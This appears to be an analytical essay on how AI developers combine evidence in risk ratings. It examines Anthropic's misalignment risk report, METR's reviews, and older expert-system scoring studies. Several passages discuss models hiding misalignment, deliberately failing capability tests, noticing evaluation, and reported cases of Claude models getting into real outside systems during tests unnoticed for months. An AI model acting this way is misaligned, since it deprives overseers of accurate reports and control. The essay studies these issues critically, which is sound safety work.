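Some evidence suggests that experts do this kind of work. OpenAI suspected that memorised flaws had inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built a version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. It warned that two of the biology tests may no longer distinguish between strong models, and it attributed large jumps in some adjusted scores mostly to increased refusals. It decided to retire another test partly because it noticed that earlier versions of the model could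 work out the number of correct answers from the name of a setting, "single_true". OpenAI also considers dependence when it designs safeguards, and trains the model's refusals separately from the filters around the model so that the two are less likely to fail together.

However, most of these corrections apply to individual tests. To allow for overlap, an assessor must also estimate how much less evidence three overlapping results provide than three independent ones. The step from "three out of four" to High includes no such estimate. The experts may have made one privately, but even good specialists can disagree about whether findings are independent, as Victor Yu and Bill Clancey did over MYCIN's meningitis rules.

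A developer could easily test whether its experts double count evidence. It could give two panels the same file, except that one panel's copy reports a single finding twice, under different names but with enough detail to reveal the repetition. If that panel gives a higher probability than the other, it is counting the finding twice.

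## Risk reports that combine claims worded as likely or unlikely

Anthropic explains far more of its reasoning in its risk reports than in its decisions about single thresholds, so outsiders can check how the parts of that reasoning fit together. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the latest report to 14 August 2026. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" in that report, up from "very low" in February. The report also covers automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons, but only the chapter on misalignment sets out a formal sum.

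### The terms of the sum

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for instance as unethical or illegal. The misalignment is severe if it could contribute to one of eight listed pathways to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research. It is pervasive if it arises across a broad range of situations, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is context-dependent if it arises only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The total risk then has five parts:

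risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + misalignment through unlisted pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment

Anthropic treats each of the first three parts as a product:

part = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm unmitigated

Numbered claims then supply a word for most of the factors.

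| Misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | "Low" (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" (Claim 3) | No claim | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | "Low" for the first two factors together (Claim 4) | | "Likely" (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the list of pathways is good enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, isn't a factor in any product, but most of the other claims depend on it.

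In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz accepts the equations as accounting identities but doubts that anyone could measure the quantities in them. The product is an identity only if "fraction unmitigated" means the fraction of the harm, not of the incidents. Suppose a company stops 99 incidents that would each have done one unit of harm, and misses one that does 1,000 units. It has stopped 99% of the incidents but only 9% of the harm. So if the worst misbehaviour is also the hardest to catch, we can learn little about the last factor from evidence that staff usually catch misbehaviour.

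Each factor also has to be judged assuming that the earlier ones have gone badly. Claim 6 concerns a model with severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. Mowshowitz rejects the claim because a company that has missed the misalignment is unlikely to have mitigated its effects. That seems mostly right, although some safeguards, such as limits on what any model can access, work whether or not anyone suspects the model.

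Claim 3 follows partly from its definitions. If pervasive misalignment is the kind that testing should reveal, a model that has passed the tests is almost by definition unlikely to have it. Misalignment that the tests missed will mostly count as context-dependent, and Anthropic is less confident about that kind. Mowshowitz adds that it may be just as dangerous. Claim 4 therefore matters more than Claim 3 for judging how worried to be.

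### A total and its largest part

None of the five parts can be negative, so the total is at least as large as the largest part. If the engineered part is "low", the total is at least "low". Mowshowitz makes this point against Anthropic's remark that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic concluded from its claims that the covered risk (the first three parts) was very low, but settled on "low" because its uncertainty had grown, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The final rating is consistent with Claim 8, but the suggestion that "very low" would also have been defensible is not.

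Anthropic could reply that "low" in Claim 8 is an upper bound and the true figure may be much smaller. The total might then be very low, but nobody has shown that it is, because an upper bound of "low" on one part can't support an upper bound of "very low" on the sum.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose "low" means an expected harm of 0.01 catastrophes, mitigation described as "likely" stops 80% of the harm, and mitigation described as "somewhat likely" stops 60%. Suppose also that pervasive misalignment has a probability of 2% and an expected harm of 0.1 catastrophes if it occurs.

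| Part | Calculation | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.01 × 0.2 | 0.0020 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.4 | 0.0008 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.01 × 0.2 | 0.0020 |
| Unlisted pathways | "Low" | 0.0100 |
| Engineered | "Low" | 0.0100 |
| Total | | 0.0248 |

On these figures, the first three parts take up most of the argument but contribute about a fifth of the total. Removing their contribution would leave 0.02. The other four fifths comes from Claims 7 and 8, which have much weaker support. The support for Claim 7 is largely that the company thought hard about pathways and found these eight. Mowshowitz objects that a developer who lists eight dangers and prepares for them has learned little about how it would cope with a ninth.

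The total is also two and a half times as large as any part called "low". Whether the sum of several low risks is still low depends on how wide the band is, and Mowshowitz finds no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". He leans towards "medium" for the same models, and it is hard to tell whether he disagrees about the risk or about what the word means.

### What readers take the words to mean

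In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled that in 1951 the office had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

Organisations have since published conflicting definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "unlikely" as a probability below 33% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. American intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for 20% to 45% and "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%. A 15% probability is therefore "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale but "very unlikely" on the intelligence analysts' scale.

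Readers don't necessarily use the definitions a report publishes for phrases such as "very unlikely". Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, tested members of the public in 24 countries and found that they read the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their readings were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the phrase. Someone who reads "very unlikely" in a risk report may well infer a higher probability than the developer meant.

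Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, found that people took the same probability phrase to mean a higher probability when it described a more severe event. MYCIN's specialists similarly let the danger of *Pseudomonas* influence the certainty factors they gave it. When a calculation multiplies probability by harm, an assessor who lets the harm influence how they choose or read the probability word counts the harm twice.

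### Four sub-claims and one conclusion

Under Claim 3, Anthropic gives four reasons to think that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Experience with earlier models suggests that it is "unlikely", and experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely". It is also "somewhat unlikely" that the current models' particular training produced it. Finally, such misalignment is "unlikely" given the alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of how the models behave.

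Several weaker reasons can add up to a stronger conclusion, but words like "unlikely" don't determine how strong. Let M be the hypothesis that a model has this kind of misalignment, and suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If each figure is the probability of M given one line of evidence alone, an assessor can recover each likelihood ratio by dividing the odds of M after that evidence by the odds before it. If the assessor then treats the four lines as independent, the combined probability depends heavily on the probability of M before any of the evidence.

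| Prior for M | What "unlikely" (20%) implies | What "somewhat unlikely" (35%) implies | M after all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ratio of 0.25 | Ratio of 0.54 | 1.8% |
| 35% | Ratio of 0.46 | Ratio of 1 | 10% |
| 20% | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2.2 | 54% |

An assessor who started at 50% should conclude that M is very unlikely. But one who started at 20% has learned nothing from the two "unlikely" findings, and should count the two "somewhat unlikely" findings as evidence for misalignment, since they leave M more probable than before. Anthropic presumably means instead that each line of evidence counts against M to some degree, which makes the phrases rough statements of evidential strength. But they are worded as probabilities, and the questions that MYCIN's builders asked their experts had the same mismatch.

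On a more cautious reading, each sub-claim separately estimates the same probability from everything the company knows. Four estimates of roughly "unlikely" would then support only "unlikely", because agreement between estimates of one quantity makes the estimate more secure but not smaller. Anthropic can reach "very unlikely" only on the evidential reading, which requires a prior and some grounds for assuming independence.

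### The assumption underneath

Claim 1 bears on whether the claims are independent. It concerns covert capabilities, which Anthropic defines as a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company relies on to evaluate and correct it. If earlier models had hidden their misalignment well, the company's good experience with them would be weak evidence of safety, and so would a reassuring alignment assessment, for the same reason. Claims 2, 4 and 5 also depend on the assumption that serious misbehaviour would have left traces. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic notes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

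A shared assumption of this kind puts a floor under the probability of M. Suppose M starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each reassuring finding has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Four independent findings divide the odds by 81 and leave M at 0.3%. Now suppose that in a fraction f of the cases where M is true, the shared assumption fails, and every finding comes out just as reassuring as it would if M were false. The likelihood ratio for n findings together is then

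(1 − f) × (1/3)ⁿ + f

If f is 10%, four findings have a joint ratio of 0.9/81 + 0.1, or 1/9. M then ends at 2.7%, nine times as high as before.

| Reassuring findings | M if all are independent | M if a shared assumption fails in 10% of cases where M is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 0.004% | 2.4% |
| Any larger number | Approaches 0 | Never below 2.4% |

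Four findings with the shared assumption provide exactly as much evidence as two without it. As n grows, the first term of the formula vanishes and the ratio approaches f, so the odds cannot fall below the prior odds times f. Double counting among capability tests also limits what extra tests can add, but here the findings may look quite different. A record of past models, an experiment in training and a set of behavioural tests have little in common except that a sufficiently covert model could pass all three.

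After the four findings, 90% of the remaining probability of M lies in the cases where the assumption fails, so a developer would gain most from evidence that holds in those cases. A fifth finding of the same kind would lower the probability of M from 2.7% to about 2.5%, whereas an equally strong finding that holds even when the assumption fails would lower it to 0.9%. Evidence from inside the model might do this, since it doesn't rely on how the model behaves, and Mowshowitz finds some reassurance in Anthropic's evidence of this kind.

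The relevant figure is how often the assumption fails among misaligned models, which can be much higher than how often it fails in general. If 5% of all models had strong covert capabilities and every one of them was misaligned, they would make up a quarter of the misaligned 20%, and the floor would be 5.9%. "Unlikely" in Claim 1 describes models in general, so a reader can't use it directly as f. Mowshowitz similarly argues that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, could weaken the alignment assessment considerably, and would weaken it much more if we suppose the model is dangerously misaligned.

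In March, METR (2026) said its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was about the possible effect of evaluation awareness.

Anthropic supports Claim 1 with evidence that its models do badly in tests of the relevant skills, such as reasoning without showing it. Most models that lack a skill will fail a test of it, so the low scores are evidence for the claim. But a model with strong covert capabilities might do badly on purpose, so relying on the scores partly assumes that Claim 1 is true. Low scores should therefore move an assessor towards Claim 1 less than equally low arithmetic scores would move them towards thinking a model can't add.

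### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic lists four limitations of its own argument. Two directly concern the shared assumption: models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and evaluation awareness might be more common. The third is that the tests might miss some context-dependent misalignment because it is harder to find than Anthropic expects, and this misalignment might also be more harmful. The fourth is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which weakens the inference from earlier models to current ones.

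Anthropic has identified the right weak points but hasn't carried them through to the claims they affect. "Very unlikely" in Claim 3 should already include the chance that Claim 1 is false. If it does, adjusting for that uncertainty again at the end counts it twice, and if it doesn't, Claim 3 is worded too strongly. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes versions of an objection and then reaches the same conclusion. Raising the overall rating was at least a move in the right direction, but nobody can check whether one step was enough when the risks are stated only in words.

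Later evidence bears on how quickly the company notices trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, was found only in August. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, so it had little reason to hide anything, yet the incident went unnoticed for seven months. This is evidence against the general idea that serious misbehaviour gets noticed, but it is little evidence about whether models can conceal it.

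Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. It found the same four cases and nothing else as bad. This is encouraging, because a scan that caught only half of such incidents would find all four again just one time in sixteen. But it is weaker evidence than those odds imply, because the four had already been found once and may be easier to find than other incidents.

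Mowshowitz also uses the quality of Anthropic's arguments as evidence, and became modestly less confident that the risk was low because they were weaker than expected. This reasoning is valid because a failed test must count against a hypothesis if a pass would count for it. How far a reader's confidence should fall depends on how often safe developers write weak arguments, which is probably quite often.

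### Conclusions that METR accepted and arguments it did not

METR had access to non-public material for several of its reviews, and it has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's ratings while criticizing how Anthropic reached them. In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. In May, METR concluded that the evidence presented was inadequate to establish this.

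Much of the problem was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The small sample matters because, even if 18% of all employees thought a model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about 5% of the time. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A missing answer is evidence of a "no" only to the extent that people who would have said "no" are more likely to leave the question blank, and nobody had shown that they were.

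Anthropic's argument also had a gap. Anthropic had considered whether the model could fully automate research, but METR objected that a model could add to the danger well before that by substantially speeding up AI research. A low probability of full automation doesn't imply a low probability of a smaller speed-up that is still dangerous.

METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. As far as METR could tell, the rating was right, but the report didn't justify it. This can happen because a developer's staff know things they left out of the report, or because the prior was low enough to justify the rating by itself. Either explanation is reassuring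 about Opus 4.6, but not a reason to trust the same method with a model whose prior is higher.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The reviewers had no evidence of their own about the models for this purpose. Their agreement is therefore a check on Anthropic's reasoning but adds little evidence, and it would be a mistake to count it as another independent finding against misalignment.

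The reviewers of the August chapter on automated research had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thought they had not. Both of METR's judgements can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, but they require different responses. Anthropic applied the CB-1 safeguards to Claude Mythos 5.1 because the model "may" have crossed the CB-1 threshold. By the same standard, a plausible crossing of the early-warning threshold would be enough to act on.

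Readers can't work through this evidence for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers, which is a fair reason. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so two competent assessors could assign it very different likelihood ratios. For outsiders, METR's conclusion is testimony, and its weight depends on how often METR would have reached the same conclusion if the risk had been high.

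### Attempts to calculate confidence in an argument

Safety engineers have tried for years to replace words like "likely" with numbers that a formula can combine into a measure of confidence in a whole argument. Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster-Shafer theory or something close to it, and two used other methods. The inventors usually supported their techniques with a worked example that gave a plausible answer, and seldom with an experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' examples and found that every technique could give implausible results. They concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

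Averaging confidence levels, for example, can hide an uncontrolled hazard. If a system has ten hazards, and engineers are 99% sure they have controlled each of nine but know they haven't controlled the tenth, their average confidence is 89%, even though their confidence that the system is safe should be zero.

A technique built on a Bayesian network obeys the rules of probability by construction, so its implausible answers must come from the structure or the numbers that someone put in. Such answers don't show that probability can't describe arguments. Graydon and Holloway's result suggests that users won't reliably notice bad inputs, and that they may trust a decimal at the top of a diagram more than the word it replaced.

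Probability theory gives one limit that doesn't require a network. If an argument needs all its claims to be true, the chance that at least one is false is no more than the sum of each claim's chance of being false. Eight claims, each held with 90% confidence, could therefore have as little as a 20% chance of all being true. That chance would be 43% if the claims were independent, and 90% if they all depended on one shared assumption that made them true or false together.

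A shared assumption helps in this calculation, although it hurt in the last one. An argument that needs every claim is more likely to hold if its claims tend to fail together, whereas findings that support the same claim are weaker evidence if they tend to fail together. Anthropic's argument has both structures, because Claim 3 rests on four converging reasons and is itself one of several claims that must all hold. No single correction for overlap can therefore be right for the whole document. The 43% is the probability that this argument for the models' safety works, not that the models are safe. Models can be safe even when an argument for their safety fails, as Opus 4.6 apparently was.

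*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines this problem in an argument that a model is unable to help much with cyberattacks. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method in which assessors search for "defeaters", or specific reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong. The paper reports that putting numbers on confidence was challenging, but that trying to do so could improve the argument. This fits Claim 3 fairly well, because anyone who tried to write a percentage beside each of its four reasons would soon have to ask what the starting probability was and what the reasons had in common.

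The same researchers proposed making the estimates for the most basic claims easier to reproduce by running a Delphi exercise with language models instead of experts. In a Delphi exercise, panelists give estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise. Anyone can rerun a panel of language models, but it can give the same answer each time and still be wrong, and models with similar training probably share many of their errors. If the claim is about what such models can hide, the panel may share the blind spot that matters most to the argument.

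## Whether incoherent scoring has led to worse decisions

An incoherent score can still lead to a good decision. MYCIN's certainty factors broke the rules of probability, but its prescriptions compared well with those of specialists. Similarly, a faulty argument apparently reached the right conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6.

### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with nine human prescribers on ten difficult cases of meningitis. The prescribers included five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a medical student, and the doctors who had treated the patients. They had to choose drugs before anyone had identified the organism. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

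The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members, 62.5% for the best of them, and 30% for the student. MYCIN's drugs would also have worked against the organism responsible in all ten cases, whereas two of the faculty members each prescribed drugs that would not have worked in one case.

Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the main limitation. MYCIN beat the best faculty member by 2 ratings out of 80. The test also covered the whole program, including its detailed, current medical knowledge and its routine checks for rare diseases that doctors forget. The result shows that MYCIN's arithmetic didn't ruin its advice. Nobody ran the same rules with better arithmetic, which might have improved the advice further.

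In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the certainty factors mattered. They reran the same ten cases after rounding every rule's factor from the original scale, which had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1, to a coarser one. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports the results.

| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases where the list of organisms changed | Cases where the treatment changed |
|---|---|---|
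| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

When MYCIN's certainty factors are rounded to a scale with two steps, only 0, 0.5 and 1 remain. A factor of 0.2 becomes 0 and a factor of 0.8 becomes 1, or certainty, yet seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs. MYCIN's designers think this is probably because a single drug covers many organisms.

The result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Apart from certainty, the most common factors in MYCIN's rules were 0.2 and 0.8, and rounding to five or ten steps leaves both unchanged. The test also used only ten cases. If a coarser scale changed the treatment in a quarter of all cases, a sample of ten would still show no change about 6% of the time. Clancey and Cooper altered the experts' numbers but kept MYCIN's rule for combining them, so they didn't test whether a better rule would have chosen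 different drugs.

### Why equal weights often work

Psychologists have a more general defence of crude scores. Earlier research had shown that "proper" linear models, which give each predictor the weight that best fits past outcomes, beat experts' intuition at tasks like predicting students' grades. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that "improper" models, whose weights aren't fitted this way, also predict well. The simplest of these weights every predictor equally.

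*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells Dawes's example of predicting whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes Daniel Kahneman's summary of the general finding. If each predictor has some validity and all are on comparable scales, a formula with equal weights is likely to predict new cases about as accurately as a regression fitted to the original sample.

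Part of the explanation is that a regression also fits chance patterns in its sample, which equal weights can't do. The other part is that the choice of weights often makes little difference. Suppose two predictors have the same spread, and compare a score that weights them equally with one that weights them 3 to 1. If the predictors correlate at 0.5, the two scores correlate at 0.96 and rank people in nearly the same order. The correlation between the scores falls to 0.89 if the predictors are uncorrelated. If the predictors correlate at −0.8, it falls to 0.55, and the choice of weights matters a great deal.

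So equal weights work best when the predictors point the same way. Somebody still has to choose relevant predictors and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Researchers predicting grades or happiness can also check the formula against actual outcomes. Where such outcomes exist, this research is at least as much a problem for developers who rely on holistic judgement as for designers of rubrics, because the simple formulas outperformed intuition.

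### One expert's numbers, combined three ways

Pathfinder, an expert system for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, allows a more direct test of the arithmetic. Its builders first used a method loosely based on Dempster-Shafer theory. They later switched to Bayes' rule without telling the pathologist who was trying out the program. After a few cases the pathologist exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

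Heckerman followed this up with a formal test in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988). The program covered 51 diseases and more than 100 features visible under a microscope, and all three methods started from the same probabilities, supplied by that pathologist.

- Simple Bayes assumed that the findings were independent given each disease.
- The odds-likelihood method multiplied likelihood ratios for each disease against its negation, which is what Heckerman's repaired certainty factors do. The resulting probabilities didn't add up to 1, so the program rescaled them.
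- The "naive Dempster-Shafer" method took the probability of a disease given each finding alone and combined these probabilities with x + y − xy.

Heckerman drew 26 cases from a library of difficult referrals and analysed 24 of them. The pathologist estimated how bad each possible misdiagnosis would be in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The table gives the average loss compared with the best diagnosis according to the pathologist's own probabilities.

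| Method | Cases with the best diagnosis | Extra loss (micromorts) | Pathologist's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 of 24 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 of 24 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 12 of 24 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

The odds-likelihood method relied on assumptions that Johnson had shown to be almost impossible to satisfy with more than two hypotheses. The pathologist liked its probabilities less, but its diagnoses were no worse for patients. The naive Dempster-Shafer method's diagnoses were worse for the average patient, by the equivalent of an extra 1 in 100 chance of death.

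It performed so badly because it put the wrong kind of number into the formula. In the running example, the hypothesis H that an AI model materially helps a novice starts at 10%, and a failed test lowers it to 5.3%. If someone enters 0.053 into x + y − xy, the failure raises the score, because the formula can never lower it. A pass and a failure together give 29%, but the correct answer is 14%. Findings unrelated to H would each enter the formula as 10%, the prior, so ten of them would give 65%. MYCIN's builders risked the same mistake with the questions they asked their experts.

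One weakness of Heckerman's test is that the same pathologist supplied the probabilities, rated the results and set the standard for the best diagnosis. Another is that Heckerman dropped two cases in which simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method had both given every disease a probability of zero, which made those two methods look better. Heckerman also warns that novices devised the Dempster-Shafer method used in the test, and claims only that the choice of method can matter in a real system.

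### Where the evidence conflicts

Crude methods do much worse when findings disagree. In a late-1980s study, *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues trained 60 volunteers at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas to diagnose an imaginary machine from its temperature and pressure. The machine was faulty 90% of the time when both readings were high and 20% of the time when only one was. Once the volunteers were right in about 85% of cases, each built a small expert system using one of six methods, then tested and adjusted it until satisfied.

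| Method | Correct when readings agreed | Correct when readings conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN (certainty factors) | 90% | 31% |
| PROSPECTOR (likelihood ratios) | 85% | 26% |
| Weighted sum | 85% | 53% |
| Fuzzy sets | 84% | 57% |
| Dempster-Shafer | 93% | 60% |
| Probability, assuming independence | 87% | 74% |

The method hardly mattered when the readings agreed, but when they conflicted, the systems built with certainty factors did worse than chance, even though their builders had handled such cases as well as the other volunteers during training. The builders had given a single high reading too much weight, apparently because they couldn't see how their rules would interact. At least one volunteer built a very accurate system with each method, so it was possible to succeed with certainty factors. The machine was imaginary and had only two readings, and experts with years of experience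 might do better. But the study does show people failing to capture what they already knew when they wrote it down as separate rules.

Overall accuracy would have hidden most of the problem. Readings conflict in only 30% of cases, so the certainty-factor systems would be right about 72% of the time, compared with 83% for the best probability method.

Simulations support the same conclusion. In *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, Wise and Henrion (1986) used a set of rules for diagnosing nuclear reactor accidents to compare several methods with a full probability calculation. In one of four tests, MYCIN's method was off by an average of 24 percentage points on the intermediate conclusions, while a method that assumed independence was off by 8. They call these results primarily illustrative because they used only one set of rules.

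In *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, Wise extended the comparison to 36 small sets of rules, where a score of 1 meant a perfect match and 0 meant random guessing. MYCIN's method was usually accurate, and its worst reported score was 0.52. Wise also tried correcting one of its flaws, its failure to lower confidence in a conclusion when the evidence for it turned out to be false. The corrected version sometimes did little better than guessing, with a worst score of 0.01. MYCIN's errors had partly cancelled each other out, so fixing one exposed another. Repairing a single fault in an AI rubric could make its scores worse in the same way.

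Builders of expert systems often replied that they could tune the numbers until the program worked. Wise, Perrin and colleagues tested this claim in *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*. They generated 109 random problems, each with two findings and one conclusion, and had a computer choose the parameters that brought each method closest to the right answers. MYCIN's method still had a typical error of 4.8 percentage points, the same as a plain weighted sum. A model with a separate parameter for each combination of findings had an error of 0.6 points. The difference came almost entirely from problems in which the combined effect of two findings was larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. AI risks often involve such interactions, for instance when an attack needs both expert knowledge and a workable plan.

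These simulations take probability theory as the standard, so someone who rejects that standard can reject the results. Vaughan and colleagues counted correct diagnoses, which is harder to dispute. Formal objections to a method also don't show how large its errors will be. In *Satisfaction of Assumptions is a Weak Predictor of Performance*, Wise created problems that fitted PROSPECTOR's assumptions exactly, yet a simple model with false assumptions performed better once it was tuned. PROSPECTOR did worse because it used a rough approximation when the findings were uncertain.

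### CVSS scores and real attacks

Software security has far more outcomes to learn from. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model trained on records of past attacks, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains both EPSS and CVSS, compared the two on attacks in October 2023. Of about 139,000 published flaws, attackers exploited about 3,850, or 2.8%.

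| Rule for what to patch | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws caught | Selected flaws that were exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | About 80,000 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | About 3,700 | 63% | 65% |

A CVSS score of 7 or more raises the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the coming month only from 2.8% to 4%, because exploited flaws were about 1.45 times as likely as other flaws to score that high. The corresponding likelihood ratio for the EPSS rule is about 66. When a team patches flaws that score 7 or more on CVSS, 96 of every 100 patches fix flaws that nobody exploits in that month.

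CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, so we should expect it to predict attacks poorly. The CVSS rule also caught more of the exploited flaws, though it selected more than twenty times as many flaws. EPSS was trained on the same kind of attack records that FIRST used to evaluate it. The comparison therefore shows how much worse decisions can be when people use an index in place of a probability, and how much thousands of recorded outcomes can improve a model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of CVSS's arithmetic.

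### Why frontier AI is a harder case

Each of these studies had a known right answer, or something close to one, because a laboratory had identified the organism, a computer had calculated the exact probability, or sensors had recorded the attack. The studies therefore can't provide an error rate for scores that nobody can check. They also can't show that incoherent scoring has led an AI developer to make a worse decision. The rating for Opus 4.6 was poorly argued, but it was apparently right.

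Catastrophes are so rare that they give almost no feedback on a scoring method. Suppose one method lets through only models with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a worse one lets through models with a 1 in 100 chance. The chance of a hundred releases without a catastrophe would be 90% under the better method and 37% under the worse one. Such a record is only about 2.5 times as likely under the better method, which makes it weaker evidence than one passed test in the running example, and too weak to tune a rubric on. Some AI scores do get feedback. People who vet skills for AI agents can learn from confirmed attacks, and people who rate jailbreaks can count how often each one works. A crude score could do well in these cases if someone kept checking and correcting it.

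Leaving out the prior also causes larger errors when the event is rare. Suppose a score correctly classifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. If half of all models are dangerous, a model it classifies as dangerous has a 90% chance of being so. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, that chance falls below 1%. This is less of a problem for capability thresholds, because frontier models that can help a novice are no longer rare, but it is a serious one for anyone who reads the same score as the chance of a disaster.

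Overlap between findings affects rankings and probabilities differently. When test scores rise and fall together, equal weights rank models almost as well as any other weights, as Dawes argued. But if the tests also share errors, a probability calculated as if they were independent will be too extreme. In Pathfinder, simple Bayes sometimes gave probabilities that were too extreme because it ignored subtle links between findings. The pathologist preferred the odds-likelihood method in 5 of the 24 cases, and Heckerman thinks that method's tendency to flatten differences partly made up for the double counting. Heckerman (1991) reports in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* that a later version of Pathfinder, which represented such links, made better diagnoses.

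Evidence about frontier models normally conflicts. The five findings on Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, pointed in different directions. When every test of a new model comes out the same way, almost any method will give the right level, as it did for the imaginary machine. Good results for a rubric on such models would therefore be little evidence that it can handle conflicting findings.

A university that admits its hundred best applicants only needs to rank them, but a developer has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous enough to need a safeguard. If a rubric ranks models perfectly, the developer can use it to choose which one to test first, but can't tell from its scores which models are above the threshold probability for a safeguard.

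Such errors matter less when precautions are taken even at a low probability of danger. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1, and the doctors who originally treated the ten meningitis patients did something similar. Their prescriptions covered every organism that turned up, but eight patients received two or three drugs, and six of those eight needed only one or none. Extra drugs have side effects, and unnecessary safeguards have drawbacks too. Still, an arithmetic error doesn't change the decision when the right and wrong figures are both above the threshold. Errors matter much more when a developer uses a score to rule out a danger, because wrongly ruling it out removes the precaution against it.

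## Coherent ways to combine the same evidence, and what they cost

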